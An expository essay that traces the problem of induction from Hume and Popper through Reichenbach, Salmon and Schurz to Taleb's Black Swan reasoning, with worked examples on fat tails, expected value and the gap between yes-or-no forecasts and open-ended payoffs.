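# From whether a generalization is true to what it costs to be wrong: Hume, Popper and black swan reasoning

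## The problem of induction, falsification and the terms of the debate

The problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. Someone who has eaten bread many times expects the next loaf to nourish. A traveler who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. The traveler's conclusion is a generalization, a claim about all cases of a kind, and both science and daily life depend on such claims. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the problem its classic form in the eighteenth century. In the twentieth, the philosopher Karl Popper answered that observation can refute a generalization but can never justify one. In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former Wall Street trader, asks instead how exposed a person is when a generalization fails.

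We need to know what Hume and Popper established, and a few terms from probability that neither of them needed, to judge whether focusing on the consequences of being wrong makes progress on the problem of induction or changes the subject.

### Hume's argument

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume divided everything people can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas include geometry and arithmetic. Thought alone shows that three times five equals half of thirty, and denying it is a contradiction. The opposite of a matter of fact, however, is always conceivable. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow, but it is not a contradiction to say that it won't.

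Hume first answered that beliefs about matters of fact that nobody has observed yet rest on cause and effect. A man believes that his friend is in France, for example, because he has a letter from him and infers what caused it. But people learn about causes only from experience. Hume wrote that even if Adam had perfect powers of reasoning on his first day, he could not have worked out from the transparency of water that it would suffocate him.

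Hume asks what supports the conclusions that people draw from experience. Experience covers only particular loaves, eaten on particular days. To get from "this kind of bread has always nourished me" to "this kind of bread will nourish me tomorrow", we need another premise. Henderson (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Problem of Induction*, calls it the Uniformity Principle, the claim that cases nobody has experienced resemble the cases people have.

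1. Every inference from observed to unobserved cases assumes that nature is uniform in this sense.
2. An argument for the assumption must be either demonstrative, which means that it proceeds by pure reasoning, or probable, which means that it proceeds from experience.
3. No demonstrative argument will do, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Something could fall from the clouds, look exactly like snow, and taste of salt or burn like fire.
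4. No probable argument will do either. Every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so an argument of this kind for uniformity goes in a circle.
5. No argument supports the assumption, then, and the inference does not rest on reasoning.

Step four is the one that people resist, on the grounds that induction has an excellent record, since the future has repeatedly resembled the past. Bertrand Russell (1912) replied in *On Induction*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, that this record consists entirely of "past futures", days that were once ahead and now lie behind. Whether future futures will resemble them is the question in dispute.

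Hume also raised a second, less famous puzzle. People are much more confident after a hundred uniform trials than after one, even though each of the hundred is no different from the first. He could not find any process of reasoning that draws a conclusion from a hundred instances but not from one.

Philosophers still disagree about how sceptical this result is. Hume explained our inferences from past to future as the product of custom, or habit. Henderson reports that some recent commentators take him to have made only that point about how minds work. The stronger conclusion, that inductive inferences are unjustified, requires the further premise that an inference has no justification if no chain of reasoning supports it. Many philosophers have accepted that premise, and many others have attacked it. The label "problem of induction" came after Hume's argument, and he seldom used the word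 "induction", according to *How We Came to Think David Hume Wrote about Induction*. He never advised anyone to stop learning from experience, and wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute its authority.

### Popper's asymmetry

Popper agreed with Hume that induction cannot be justified, and he thought that adding a principle of induction would not help. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he pointed out that any principle scientists used to justify their generalizations would itself be a universal claim. Supporting it by experience would require a higher principle of induction, which would require a still higher one, and so on without end. He thought that claiming only that generalizations are probable would lead to the same regress, because a rule for assigning those probabilities would also need a justification.

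Popper and Russell disagree here. Russell held that probability is all anyone should seek. He argued that experience can neither prove nor disprove the inductive principle, so people must either accept it for its own evident plausibility or give up every expectation about the future. On his view, a man who had seen a great many white swans and judged that all swans were probably white might have reasoned perfectly well. The existence of black swans would not show that he had reasoned badly, because improbable things happen. Knowing how much color varies within animal species would have given him reason for more caution, but that is additional evidence, and his first estimate would still be correct relative to the evidence he had. Popper does not accept that the man reasoned well. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who wants to weigh a possible loss by its probability needs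 something like Russell's view.

Popper's alternative to induction rests on a point of logic: a single black swan contradicts the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans entails it. If all swans are white, then the swan on this river is white; the swan on this river is black; therefore not all swans are white. This form of inference, called modus tollens, is deductive, so Hume's argument does not apply to it. Popper concluded that scientists should propose hypotheses, deduce predictions from them and try hard to refute them, and he made refutability the criterion for calling a theory empirical. He called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated", meaning that it has stood up so far, but he denied that the tests show that it is true or even probable.

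Popper conceded that the asymmetry between proving and refuting a generalization is less clear in practice than in logic. A defender can always rescue a generalization by adding a special assumption or changing a definition. For example, he can say that a black bird is not a swan because swans are white by definition. This is logically consistent, so Popper proposed a rule of method under which scientists agree in advance not to rescue generalizations this way. A refutation is therefore conclusive only among people who have accepted that the bird is black and that it is a swan.

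### The chicken, the turkey and the Black Swan

The first sighting of a black swan in Australia refuted the generalization that all swans are white, but it harmed no one. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) remarks that the sighting may have been an interesting surprise for a few ornithologists. Russell had already described a more harmful surprise, in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell observed that more refined views about the uniformity of nature would have been useful to the chicken.

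Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, replaces the chicken with a turkey that is fed for a thousand days. Each meal confirms to the turkey's "statistical department", a joke aimed at banks, that human beings care about its welfare, and the statistical significance grows with every meal. On day 1,001 the turkey discovers that the conclusion was false.

Logically, the turkey is in the same position as the swan watcher. Each generalizes from a long run of confirmations, and one counterexample refutes the generalization. But the turkey cannot correct its belief afterwards, because the event that refutes the belief also kills the turkey. Its confidence also grows as the slaughter approaches, and is highest the evening before, when its record of confirmations is longest.

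Fables like the turkey's are weak evidence of how often long-standing regularities fail, because the reader knows about the farmer from the start and nobody tells stories about regularities that continue to hold. But the turkey's case does show that two generalizations can be equally well supported by evidence and still have very different consequences if they turn out to be false.

In lower case, a black swan is the counterexample to "all swans are white". Taleb capitalizes the term for an event with three attributes: it lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and people afterwards make up explanations that make it seem predictable. The bird itself lacks the extreme impact, but the outbreak of war in 1914 had all three attributes for most people alive at the time. Taleb insists that Black Swans depend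 on the observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for the victims but not for the people who planned them, just as the turkey's last day does not surprise the farmer. Nobody can therefore draw up a single list of Black Swans that is valid for all observers, and Taleb calls trying to do so the most severe misreading of his book. A Black Swan can also be a happy event, such as an unforeseen discovery.

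In a footnote to the prologue, Taleb separates his problem from the philosophers' problem of induction. The logical question, he writes, concerns the possibility of an exception, while his own concerns the role of exceptional events, specifically how they make the world harder to predict and why people need to be robust to the bad ones and exposed to the good ones. He has not always separated the two problems so clearly. Taleb's *Glossary* to the same book defines the problem of induction as the "logical-philosophical extension" of the Black Swan problem. In an interview with the philosopher Constantine Sandis for *Philosophy Now*, published as Sandis, *Nassim Nicholas Taleb*, he described his question about how to respond to the unknown as going "way beyond" induction as philosophers usually phrase it. The footnote is the most careful of these statements and the best one to judge his position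 by. In it, he concedes that he has not solved Hume's problem and claims that a different problem matters more.

### Tails, averages and unknown odds

How much an exception matters depends partly on the kind of quantity involved. A probability distribution gives the likelihood of each value of a quantity, and its tails are the ends, where the extreme values lie. Extreme values contribute almost nothing to totals and averages in a thin-tailed distribution, but they dominate them in a fat-tailed one. Taleb's *Errors, Robustness and the Fourth Quadrant* describes fat tails in terms of the outsized role that a single observation can play.

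Body weight is thin-tailed. Adding the heaviest person on the planet, at 600 kilograms, to a thousand people who average 70 kilograms raises their total weight by less than one percent. Wealth is fat-tailed. Taleb says that adding Bill Gates to a thousand people multiplies their total wealth by more than 100,000, while the factor is 1,000 in a note printed with the interview by Sandis. The factor depends on how much the thousand people own. If each has $100,000 and Gates has $50 billion, he multiplies the total by about 500; to reach Taleb's figure, they would have to own about $500 each. With any of these factors, Gates holds nearly all of the group's wealth. Taleb calls the thin-tailed domain Mediocristan and the fat-tailed one Extremistan.

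A weaker form of Popper's asymmetry applies here. Taleb told Sandis that Extremistan can look like Mediocristan, but never the reverse. A fat-tailed quantity may produce only ordinary values for years before an enormous one reveals its fat tails, so no run of ordinary values proves that the tails are thin. A thin-tailed distribution makes an enormous value extremely improbable but not impossible, so observing one refutes thin tails only statistically, whereas observing a black swan deductively refutes the claim that all swans are white.

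Tails matter most to people who care about amounts. Some questions need only a yes or a no; a woman is pregnant or she is not. An investor, by contrast, wants to know how often she will win or lose and also how much each time. The standard way to combine the two is expected value, the sum of all payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

expected value = (p₁ × x₁) + (p₂ × x₂) + …

Here each x is a payoff, the gain or loss that an outcome brings to a particular person or group, and each p is the probability of that outcome. If a coin toss pays $3 on heads and costs $1 on tails, its expected value is half of $3 minus half of $1, or $1. No single toss pays $1, but the average payoff approaches $1 over many tosses. This is one reason to be careful with expected value when there will be only one toss.

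The formula also needs probabilities, and a small error in one of them can outweigh everything else in the calculation. A possible loss of a million dollars lowers the expected value by $100 if its probability is one in ten thousand, and by $1,000 if it is one in a thousand. The probabilities are known for a coin or a roulette wheel, but it is doubtful that any such figure exists for a war or an untried technology. The usual names for this difference come from the economist Frank Knight (1921), who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Theory implied that perfect competition should eliminate profits, yet profits persisted, and Knight examined the role of unmeasurable uncertainty in an economy where they do.

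Fat tails are not the same thing as Knightian uncertainty, although some critics say that Taleb merely renamed Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A lottery with published odds is risk in Knight's sense, even though one jackpot can exceed all the other prizes combined. When making decisions, Taleb deliberately links the two by treating any quantity whose behavior he does not know as though it belonged to Extremistan.

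Hume and Popper did not need this vocabulary, because they were asking how evidence bears on the truth of a generalization. On that question, "all swans are white" and "the farmer will feed me tomorrow" are in the same position. Hume wrote that he was quite satisfied as an agent and wanted to know the foundation of the inference only as a philosopher, while Popper gave scientists a way to test their theories. But people also have to decide whether to eat bread or lend money, and they do so using generalizations that no argument guarantees. If one of these fails, the result may be anything from a moment's embarrassment to the loss of everything they have. This raises the question of what someone should do when they must act on a generalization that may fail.

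## What to do when no generalization is justified: four answers

People eat bread and lend money without first justifying induction, and Hume thought they could not do otherwise. Three later writers, Popper, Taleb and the German-born philosopher Hans Reichenbach, tried to say how people should act. None claimed to show that any particular generalization will hold tomorrow, so each had to offer another basis for action.

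### Custom and moderate doubt

In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the fifth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines another newcomer to the world who, like Adam, reasons well but has no experience. After seeing flame and heat together many times, he expects heat whenever he sees a flame, although he has found no new argument. Hume attributes the change to custom, or habit, by which repetition leads people to expect the same again. This also solves his puzzle about the hundred uniform trials, since a habit needs repetition to form.

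On Hume's account, nobody decides to trust experience. He describes belief as an especially vivid and steady way of conceiving something. He thinks it is as involuntary as the love we feel when someone is kind to us. He calls custom "the great guide of human life" because without it people could not adapt means to ends, and all action would stop. He also thinks it is better that we make this inference by instinct, since reasoning is slow, absent in infants and prone to error.

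In *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, the last section of the *Enquiry*, Hume first considers the extreme doubt associated with the ancient Greek sceptic Pyrrho. If everyone lived by it, he argues, people would sit in a stupor until they starved, but he sees little danger of this because the first trivial event of the day would dispel their doubts. He recommends a "mitigated" scepticism, which takes two forms. One is to maintain some doubt, caution and modesty in every inquiry and decision. The other is to keep to subjects within daily practice and experience, and to leave alone questions such as the origin of worlds.

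Custom explains why people act, but it does not separate good habits from bad ones. Taleb's turkey has the custom too after a thousand meals. Hume suggests in the fifth section that the instinct "may be infallible in its operations", but he concedes in the last that, like other instincts, it "may be fallacious and deceitful". His remedy is general modesty, which gives no guidance on where to be most careful. Keeping to matters of daily experience would not have helped the turkey either, since its meals were part of daily experience.

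Taleb complains in the interview with Sandis that Hume came to find his own problem ridiculous and left it "in the philosophical cabinet". Sandis replies that Hume meant mitigated scepticism to be useful. Hume's text supports Sandis, since its chief objection to extreme doubt is that no lasting good can come of it. Taleb would do better to object that neither form of mitigated scepticism distinguishes a doubtful belief that would do little harm if it were false from one that would be ruinous.

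### Reichenbach's wager

Reichenbach agreed with Hume that induction is a habit, but wanted to know whether it is a good one. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from his book *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he argued that Hume demanded too much by assuming that we can justify an inference only by proving that it leads to true conclusions. Suppose a physician tells a gravely ill man, "I don't know whether an operation will save you, but if anything can, an operation can." The man has a good reason to have the operation, even though he has no assurance that it will work. Reichenbach admitted that the physician's knowledge comes from induction, so he borrowed only the form of the reasoning. He set out to show, without using induction, that if any method can make successful predictions, induction can.

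To do this he needed an exact aim. He took the aim of induction to be finding series of events whose frequency converges toward a limit. Suppose that it has rained on 30 of the first 100 days in a record, a frequency of 0.3. If m is the number of rainy days among the first n days, the frequency is

fₙ = m / n

and it has a limit p if, for any margin we choose, however small, there is a day after which fₙ always stays within that margin of p. Reichenbach's rule, usually known as the straight rule, is to take the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the limit and to keep correcting it as the record grows. If there is a limit, this rule must eventually get close to it and stay close, because that is what having a limit means. If there is no limit, no method can find one.

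Reichenbach compared the inductive reasoner to a fisherman who does not know whether there are fish in the sea and takes his net anyway. Schurz (2021), in *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction*, gives a table that the American philosopher Wesley Salmon used to reconstruct the argument. With finding limits as the aim, it comes to this:

| | The frequency has a limit | The frequency has no limit |
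|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Success | Failure |
| Use another method | Success or failure | Failure |

Induction does at least as well as any other method in both columns, and better than some in the first. Decision theorists say that such an option dominates its rivals. A person can choose a dominant option without any estimate of how likely each column is. This helps here because Hume's argument leaves us no way to say how likely it is that the world is orderly.

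But the bottom-right entry depends on the aim. Schurz points out that people mostly want to predict particular events, and another method could succeed at that where induction fails. A clairvoyant could conceivably call every toss of a fair coin correctly, while someone who goes by past frequencies is right half the time. If the aim is to find the limit of a frequency, the table is correct but close to trivial. It also doesn't guarantee success by any particular time, since after any finite number of observations the frequency so far may still be as far from its limit as possible.

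A more damaging objection is that the argument vindicates infinitely many other rules equally well. Reichenbach saw this himself. Any rule that adds a correction to the observed frequency will find the same limit, provided that the correction shrinks to zero as the record grows. For example, consider the rule

estimate = fₙ − 1,000 / n

where any result below zero counts as zero. A turkey that has eaten every day has an observed frequency of 1. On day 1,000 the straight rule gives an estimate of 1, so the turkey expects food always. The rival rule gives 1 − 1, or zero, so the turkey expects never to be fed again. If the meals continued, the rival estimate would rise to 0.9 by day 10,000 and to 0.999 by day one million, and it would approach the same limit as the straight rule. With a suitable correction, we can get any estimate we like from any finite record, and Reichenbach's table is equally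 favorable to all of these rules.

He answered that the choice among them hardly matters, because they all arrive at the same value if continued long enough, and that the straight rule carries the smallest risk. The first point does not help someone who has to decide on day 1,000. Schurz notes, against the second, that a corrected rule approaches the limit faster under some conditions.

Schurz has a repair, which starts from another of Reichenbach's remarks. If a clairvoyant kept succeeding, an inductive reasoner could notice this and start consulting the clairvoyant. Schurz therefore applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. His "meta-inductivist" watches the other methods and predicts a weighted average of their predictions, giving more weight to those with better records. Each prediction earns a score between 0 and 1. With m rival methods and n rounds, Schurz proves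 that

meta-inductivist's average score ≥ best rival's average score − 1.78 × √(ln m / n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With ten rivals, the meta-inductivist trails the best of them by at most about 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. The theorem holds for any sequence of events whatever, so it does not assume that nature is uniform. It is a real advance on Reichenbach's table, although it covers only methods that the meta-inductivist can observe, and the guarantee concerns an average over many rounds.

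The claim that we lose nothing by using induction also needs qualifying. The fisherman loses nothing by taking his net, and a person who must predict somehow loses nothing, in Reichenbach's terms, by predicting inductively. But Reichenbach's table counts every failure the same, and Schurz's scores limit how bad any one failure can be. The turkey predicts food every morning and is right on 1,000 days out of 1,001, a success rate of 99.9 percent, but it is killed on the day it is wrong. Reichenbach called our predictions wagers and wrote that "our stake is not low", since our lives depend on them, but he argued only for which way to bet and left open how much.

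### Popper's preference and Salmon's objection

Popper could not accept Reichenbach's solution, because he denied that people use induction at all. He gave his own answer in the first chapter of *Objective Knowledge* (1972) and restated it two years later. He split the practical problem into two questions: which theory we should rely on when we act, and which we should prefer. He answered that we should rely on none, because nobody can show that any theory is true or reliable, but that we should prefer the best-tested one. A person of action has to choose, since doing nothing is also an action, and every action presupposes some theory about the world. Popper thought it rational to choose the theory that has come out best in critical discussion so far, because he knew of nothing more rational than critical discussion.

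He also gave a second version, which the philosopher David Miller had suggested to him. This version first considers a proposal for action, such as giving a patient a certain drug, without asking which theory it relies on. A rational person wants the proposal to survive the hardest criticism anyone can make. Critics will use the best-tested theories they have, so a proposal that ignores modern medicine will fail. It is rational to adopt a proposal that survives.

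Popper admitted that there are no good reasons to expect that acting on the best-tested theory will succeed. Even if our physical theories are true, he wrote, the regularities we rely on might disintegrate in the next second, and there are infinitely many possible causes of disaster. He thought most of these possibilities were not worth worrying about because nobody can do anything about them. He advised people to expect that something may go wrong with even the best theory, but he called this a "trivial caution" and did not dwell on it.

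Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, opens his objection with a story about a physicist on an airplane who bet a stewardess a miniature bottle of Scotch that a child's helium balloon would move toward the front of the cabin when the plane accelerated. The prediction came true, which satisfied the child's curiosity, refuted the theory that all loose objects move backward, and won the physicist a drink. Salmon's point is that these are different uses of a prediction. A false prediction can be very valuable to someone testing a theory but is worth nothing to someone betting on it. Popper's account of science deals mainly with testing, and Salmon wanted to know what it offers someone placing a bet.

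He argues that reports of past observations imply nothing about the future, so anyone who wants to predict must add a generalization as a premise. Infinitely many generalizations fit the observations so far, and they lead to incompatible predictions. Popper picks the best corroborated one. But he insists that corroboration is only a report on past performance and has no bearing on future performance, because otherwise it would be a form of induction. Corroboration then gives no reason to prefer one generalization to another when predicting. On this argument, Popper must either let past tests count as evidence about the future, which is induction, or leave anyone who has to act without guidance.

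The philosopher John Watkins defended Popper by arguing that if someone must choose between two hypotheses, it is rational to choose the better corroborated one, since there is "nothing else to go on". Salmon answered that there are plenty of other things to go on, such as flipping a coin or counting the letters in each hypothesis and taking the shorter one. Watkins means that there is no other rational basis, but the dispute is about whether corroboration is a rational basis at all. Salmon thought Popper's remark that no method is more rational than critical discussion did no better. If every method is equally unfounded, a believer in Chinese fortune cookies can also say that no method is more rational than consulting them. Salmon wanted some reason to think that the better-tested theory is the better bet, not certainty.

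*Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) gives one Popperian reply, that Salmon has not refuted Popper's case against induction. This is true, but Salmon's objection does not depend on refuting it, because a person can think that induction has no justification and still point out that Popper has not replaced it.

Forrester (2020), in *Salmon on rational prediction*, gives a fuller reply. He argues that Popper is not at fault for failing to supply the justification Salmon wants, because no justification of anything is possible. He adds that solving practical problems takes more than prediction. People guess at a solution, look for what is wrong with it, and keep monitoring it once it is in place. In the comments, a reader raised the case of a woman deciding whether to leave a building by the elevator or the window. If past tests have no bearing on what will happen, the reader argued, she might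 as well flip a coin. Forrester answered that an unrefuted theory implies that jumping may hurt her, and that the idea that she can jump safely is refuted because it conflicts with this theory.

This deals with ideas that have already failed a test, but not with the rivals Salmon had in mind. One such rival is the theory that falls from windows injured people until this morning and are harmless from now on. This theory and the ordinary one contradict each other, and every observation to date fits both. A Popperian can object that "until this morning" is an arbitrary addition that solves no problem, and Popper's rules of method do forbid such additions. Salmon would then ask why theories that obey those rules should make better predictions about this afternoon.

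In *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, Frederick (2020) writes as a Popperian but gives up the part of Popper's answer that Salmon attacked. He thinks Popper slipped into induction by calling it rational to act on the best-tested theory, because that advice makes sense only if the theory will keep succeeding. On Frederick's view, reason permits people to act either on the best-tested theory or against it. Scientists act against a theory whenever they try to refute it. Galileo built a telescope although the best optical theory of his day ruled it out, and Edison produced an electric light that scientists had unanimously considered impossible.

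Frederick's version is consistent, but the woman at the window can no longer get any advice from it. He remarks that anyone who wants to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies can try many ways besides jumping from the tenth floor. That is obviously right, but nothing in his account of rational permission explains why. Any of these experiments would test the law equally well. The jump is foolish because the experimenter would probably die if the law holds, whereas Galileo, with his telescope, risked only some glass and some time.

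Salmon's objection therefore succeeds against Popper's answer as Popper gave it. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, goes further and concludes that the whole project was bound to fail, because science cannot do without inductive inference. When Watkins defended Popper, he granted that practical choices depend on what is at stake, then considered two hypotheses that were "on a par utility-wise", so that the stakes would not affect the choice. This was a reasonable way to isolate the role of corroboration, but it removed the part of the problem that interests Taleb.

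### Taleb's argument, premise by premise

Taleb's reasoning in the 2008 interview with Sandis and in *The Black Swan* comes to the following:

1. People act on the possible consequences of their beliefs, and not on how strongly they hold them.
2. Nobody can compute the probability of a very rare event, because the rarer the event, the fewer cases there are to estimate it from.
3. The consequences of such an event are much easier to work out than its probability.
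4. A decision should rest on what the person deciding can find out.
5. People can often change what an event would do to them, even when they can neither predict nor prevent it.
6. People should therefore arrange their exposure, meaning what they gain or lose under each possible outcome, so that they survive bad surprises and benefit from good ones.

Taleb asserts the first three premises outright and mostly takes the fourth and fifth for granted.

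Taleb's examples for the first premise are a person who refuses to eat a plant despite being 99 percent sure it is harmless, and a person who accepts a bet despite having only a 0.1 percent belief in winning. They show that strength of belief alone does not determine what to do. They do not support Taleb's much stronger claim that "beliefs have little to do with what we do in real life". The usual calculation for the plant uses the 99 percent as well as the harm, and people eat salad every day because they are far more than 99 percent sure it is harmless. The premise also describes how people behave, while the argument's conclusion is advice, so the argument needs the fourth premise to connect them.

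*The Black Swan* states the second premise without qualification: "The probabilities of very rare events are not computable." This is true when nobody knows the mechanism well enough to calculate the probability and the record is too short to estimate it. Wars that kill more than 20 million people, for example, are far less common than wars that kill a few thousand, so there are very few cases to count. A lottery jackpot is also rare, but anyone can calculate its probability from the rules. The premise still holds for most of the events Taleb cares about, including wars and market crashes.

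This doubt is much narrower than Hume's, which applies to the next loaf of bread as much as to the next war. Sandis suggested to Taleb that to avoid being the turkey, a person has to learn from past irregularities, and so has to base decisions on facts about the past. Taleb did not deny this. He answered that total scepticism is unworkable, and recalled the story that Pyrrho walked into obstacles because he doubted they existed. He preferred Sextus Empiricus, a later Greek sceptic and supposedly a physician, who accepted that a scar is a sign of an earlier wound and would not have stepped off a cliff. Taleb therefore relies on ordinary induction for many things, but not where one event can outweigh all the rest. The third premise must also draw on some kind of experience, and whether it can do so without bringing back the problem of induction is a separate dispute.

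The fifth premise turns all this into advice. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb writes that becoming robust to errors is a much easier way to deal with Black Swans than improving predictions. His examples of good exposure are scientific discovery and venture capital, where people typically have little to lose and much to gain from a rare event, so he advises them to tinker and collect as many such chances as they can. His example of bad preparation is the Maginot Line, a wall the French built after the First World War along the route of the previous German invasion. Hitler's army went around it. The French had prepared for one particular event, and Taleb told Sandis that the next large surprise will not resemble whatever people have in mind.

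This advice is hard to follow completely, because every precaution protects against some things and not others. In the same prologue, Taleb imagines a legislator who makes airlines install locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before September 11, 2001. The doors would have prevented the attacks, but they would have been no help in an earthquake. A cash reserve is useful in many more kinds of emergency, but it becomes worthless if the currency collapses. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and we can't judge how robust we are without some idea of what might go wrong.

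### From the theory to the person who relies on it

Neither Popper nor Taleb thinks that a long record of success makes a generalization reliable, and both expect even good theories to fail. But Popper assesses the theory, while Taleb assesses the position of the person who relies on it.

Suppose two people accept the generalization that a certain company always repays its debts, which has survived every test so far. One of them lends the company a twentieth of her savings. The other mortgages his house and lends everything he can raise. Popper's method leads to the same verdict for both, because they rely on the same theory and the same record of tests. Taleb's method leads to different verdicts, because if the company defaults, the first lender has a bad year and the second loses his home. Taleb can reach these verdicts without deciding whether the generalization is true, and he would not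 change them if the company repaid another hundred loans.

Miller's version of Popper's answer is closer to Taleb's because it has people criticize proposals for action as well as theories. But they base their criticism on the best-tested theories. If the best-tested theory is that the company always repays, the proposal to mortgage the house passes. Taleb would have them criticize the proposal again, this time assuming that the theory is false. This makes Popper's "trivial caution" that something may go wrong the main test of a plan.

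The change also lets Taleb respond to Salmon's difficulty, although he does not discuss Salmon. He grants that infinitely many theories fit any set of observations and that their forecasts differ wildly. Salmon asks which of these theories a rational person should use. Taleb advises depending less on the answer, by choosing a position that would be tolerable under many of them. This works only for people who have such a position. The woman in the building has to leave by the elevator or the window, and has no third option that is safe under every theory of falling. She needs a reason to expect the window to be more dangerous, and for that she has to go back to induction, or to custom.

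Popper wrote that animals often perish along with their beliefs, as the turkey does, while human beings frequently outlive theirs. His method of trial and error requires someone to survive each error and make the next trial. Scientists usually survive the refutation of their theories, but a lender who has mortgaged his house, or a bank that has borrowed thirty times its capital, can be ruined by an error unless someone has arranged protection beforehand.

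## Payoff asymmetry: why being right often can still lose

The two lenders who trust the same company face the same uncertain quantity x, the share of its debts that the company will repay. They differ in their exposure, the function f(x) that gives a person's payoff for each value of x. If the company repays half, the woman who lent a twentieth of her savings loses 2.5 percent of them, while the man who mortgaged his house loses half of everything he could raise. A better forecast of x would have helped both, but each could also have changed f by lending less.

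Taleb (2012), in the lecture draft *Why We Don't Know What We Talk About When We Talk About Probability*, complains that people who discuss rare events nearly always talk about x. His examples include unemployment in Senegal, which affects the International Monetary Fund's accounts but presumably not your grandmother's. When he advises people to arrange their exposure, he is advising them to work on f. But calculating an expected value requires knowing how likely each x is, as well as knowing f.

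### A trader who expects a rise and bets on a fall

Taleb gives his best-known example in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001). At a meeting he said that the stock market would probably rise slightly over the next week, and he put the probability at about 70 percent. Someone pointed out that he had just boasted of a very large bet that the market would fall. Taleb replied that he had not changed his mind and now felt like betting even more. To explain himself, he supposes that the market has a 70 percent chance of rising, by 1 percent on average, and a 30 percent chance of falling, by 10 percent on average. The expected change is then

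(0.7 × 1%) + (0.3 × −10%) = 0.7% − 3% = −2.3%

Someone who owns stocks can expect to lose an average of 2.3 percent a week, and someone who bets the same amount on a fall can expect to gain 2.3 percent. Over ten weeks that match these odds exactly, the bet loses 1 percent seven times and gains 10 percent three times, for a total gain of 23 percent before compounding. Taleb's bet is therefore the better position, even though it loses in most weeks because the market rises as he forecast.

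Taleb made up the numbers, so the story is not evidence that markets usually behave this way. It does show that whether the market will rise is a different question from whether to own it. His argument still depends on probabilities, though. If the chance of a fall were 5 percent instead of 30 percent, the expected change would be a gain of 0.45 percent, and his bet would lose money on average.

### Yes-or-no forecasts and open-ended payoffs

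Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, generalizes the trader's case. A binary payoff takes one of two values, as in a casino bet or a wager on who wins an election. An open-ended payoff can take any value in a range with no limit on at least one side. Deaths in a war, the size of a market crash and the sales of a new product are open-ended, or have a limit too remote to matter in practice.

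The average of a series of binary outcomes quickly becomes stable because no single outcome can change it much. In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb calculates that the chance of getting at least 50 percent more heads than expected in 1,000 coin tosses is below one in 10¹⁸. With an open-ended, fat-tailed payoff, however, one outcome can outweigh all the others, so a forecaster's percentage of correct calls may have little to do with how much money the forecasts make.

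Morgan Stanley correctly predicted a fall in the American property market, but it set up a position that would profit from a mild decline and lose heavily in a severe one. The decline was severe, and the bank lost billions in 2007. Taleb's lighter example is the owner of a Lebanese ski resort who left $100 at a shrine of the Virgin Mary and wished for snow. So much fell that avalanches closed the resort, and he said he should have given only $25.

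Taleb measures the mistake by comparing two quantities. Take a threshold K, such as $1 million of flood damage, and let the payoff be the damage itself. If p(x) is the probability density of x, then

I₁ = ∫ x p(x) dx, taken from K to infinity

I₂ = K × (probability that x exceeds K)

I₁ is the expected payoff from floods above the threshold, with each flood counted at its actual size. I₂ is the same expectation with each flood counted as exactly $1 million of damage. The ratio I₁/I₂ is therefore the average size of these floods divided by the threshold.

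Under thin tails, this ratio tends to 1 as K grows, because a thin-tailed quantity that exceeds a very high threshold usually exceeds it only slightly. For the bell curve, the ratio is about 1.4 at a threshold exceeded one time in ten, and about 1.06 at a threshold exceeded one time in ten thousand.

Many fat-tailed quantities instead follow a power law, which means that for large K the probability of exceeding K is proportional to K^(−α). The smaller the exponent α, the fatter the tail. In the simplest case the probability is exactly K^(−α). Then I₂ is K × K^(−α), or K^(1−α), and working out the integral for I₁ gives the same expression multiplied by α/(α − 1). So

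I₁ / I₂ = α / (α − 1)

Other power laws approach this ratio as K grows. The formula requires α to be greater than 1, since otherwise the expected payoff is infinite. If the chance of a flood above $1 million is 1 percent a year, the limiting ratios give these results:

| Tail | I₁ / I₂ | Expected yearly damage from floods above $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | 1 | $10,000 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 1.5 | $15,000 |
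| Power law, α = 1.5 | 3 | $30,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.15 | about 7.7 | about $77,000 |

A forecaster who knows that the probability is 1 percent has made a perfect yes-or-no forecast in every row, but could still misjudge the damage by a factor of nearly eight. The fattest tail in the table is plausible. Taleb notes that the "80/20" pattern, in which 20 percent of the people own 80 percent of the land, corresponds to an α of about 1.16.

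Uncertainty about α raises the expected ratio. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the ratio is either 6 or 2.25, and its average is 4.125. If α were known to be 1.5, the average of those two values, the ratio would be only 3.

Taleb uses this result to dispute the conclusion that people worry too much about real disasters. Psychologists draw that conclusion from a well-known finding that people overestimate small probabilities, which they established with bets that pay a fixed sum at stated odds. Taleb accepts that the finding may well hold for such bets, but real disasters vary in size. Suppose someone treats a 1 percent chance of a flood as though it were 5 percent. If α is 3, that is too high, because accounting for the size of floods is equivalent to raising the probability to 1.5 percent. If α is 1.15, it is too low, because the equivalent probability is 7.7 percent. So the laboratory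 finding does not prove that people worry too much about floods, though Taleb's argument does not prove that they worry the right amount either.

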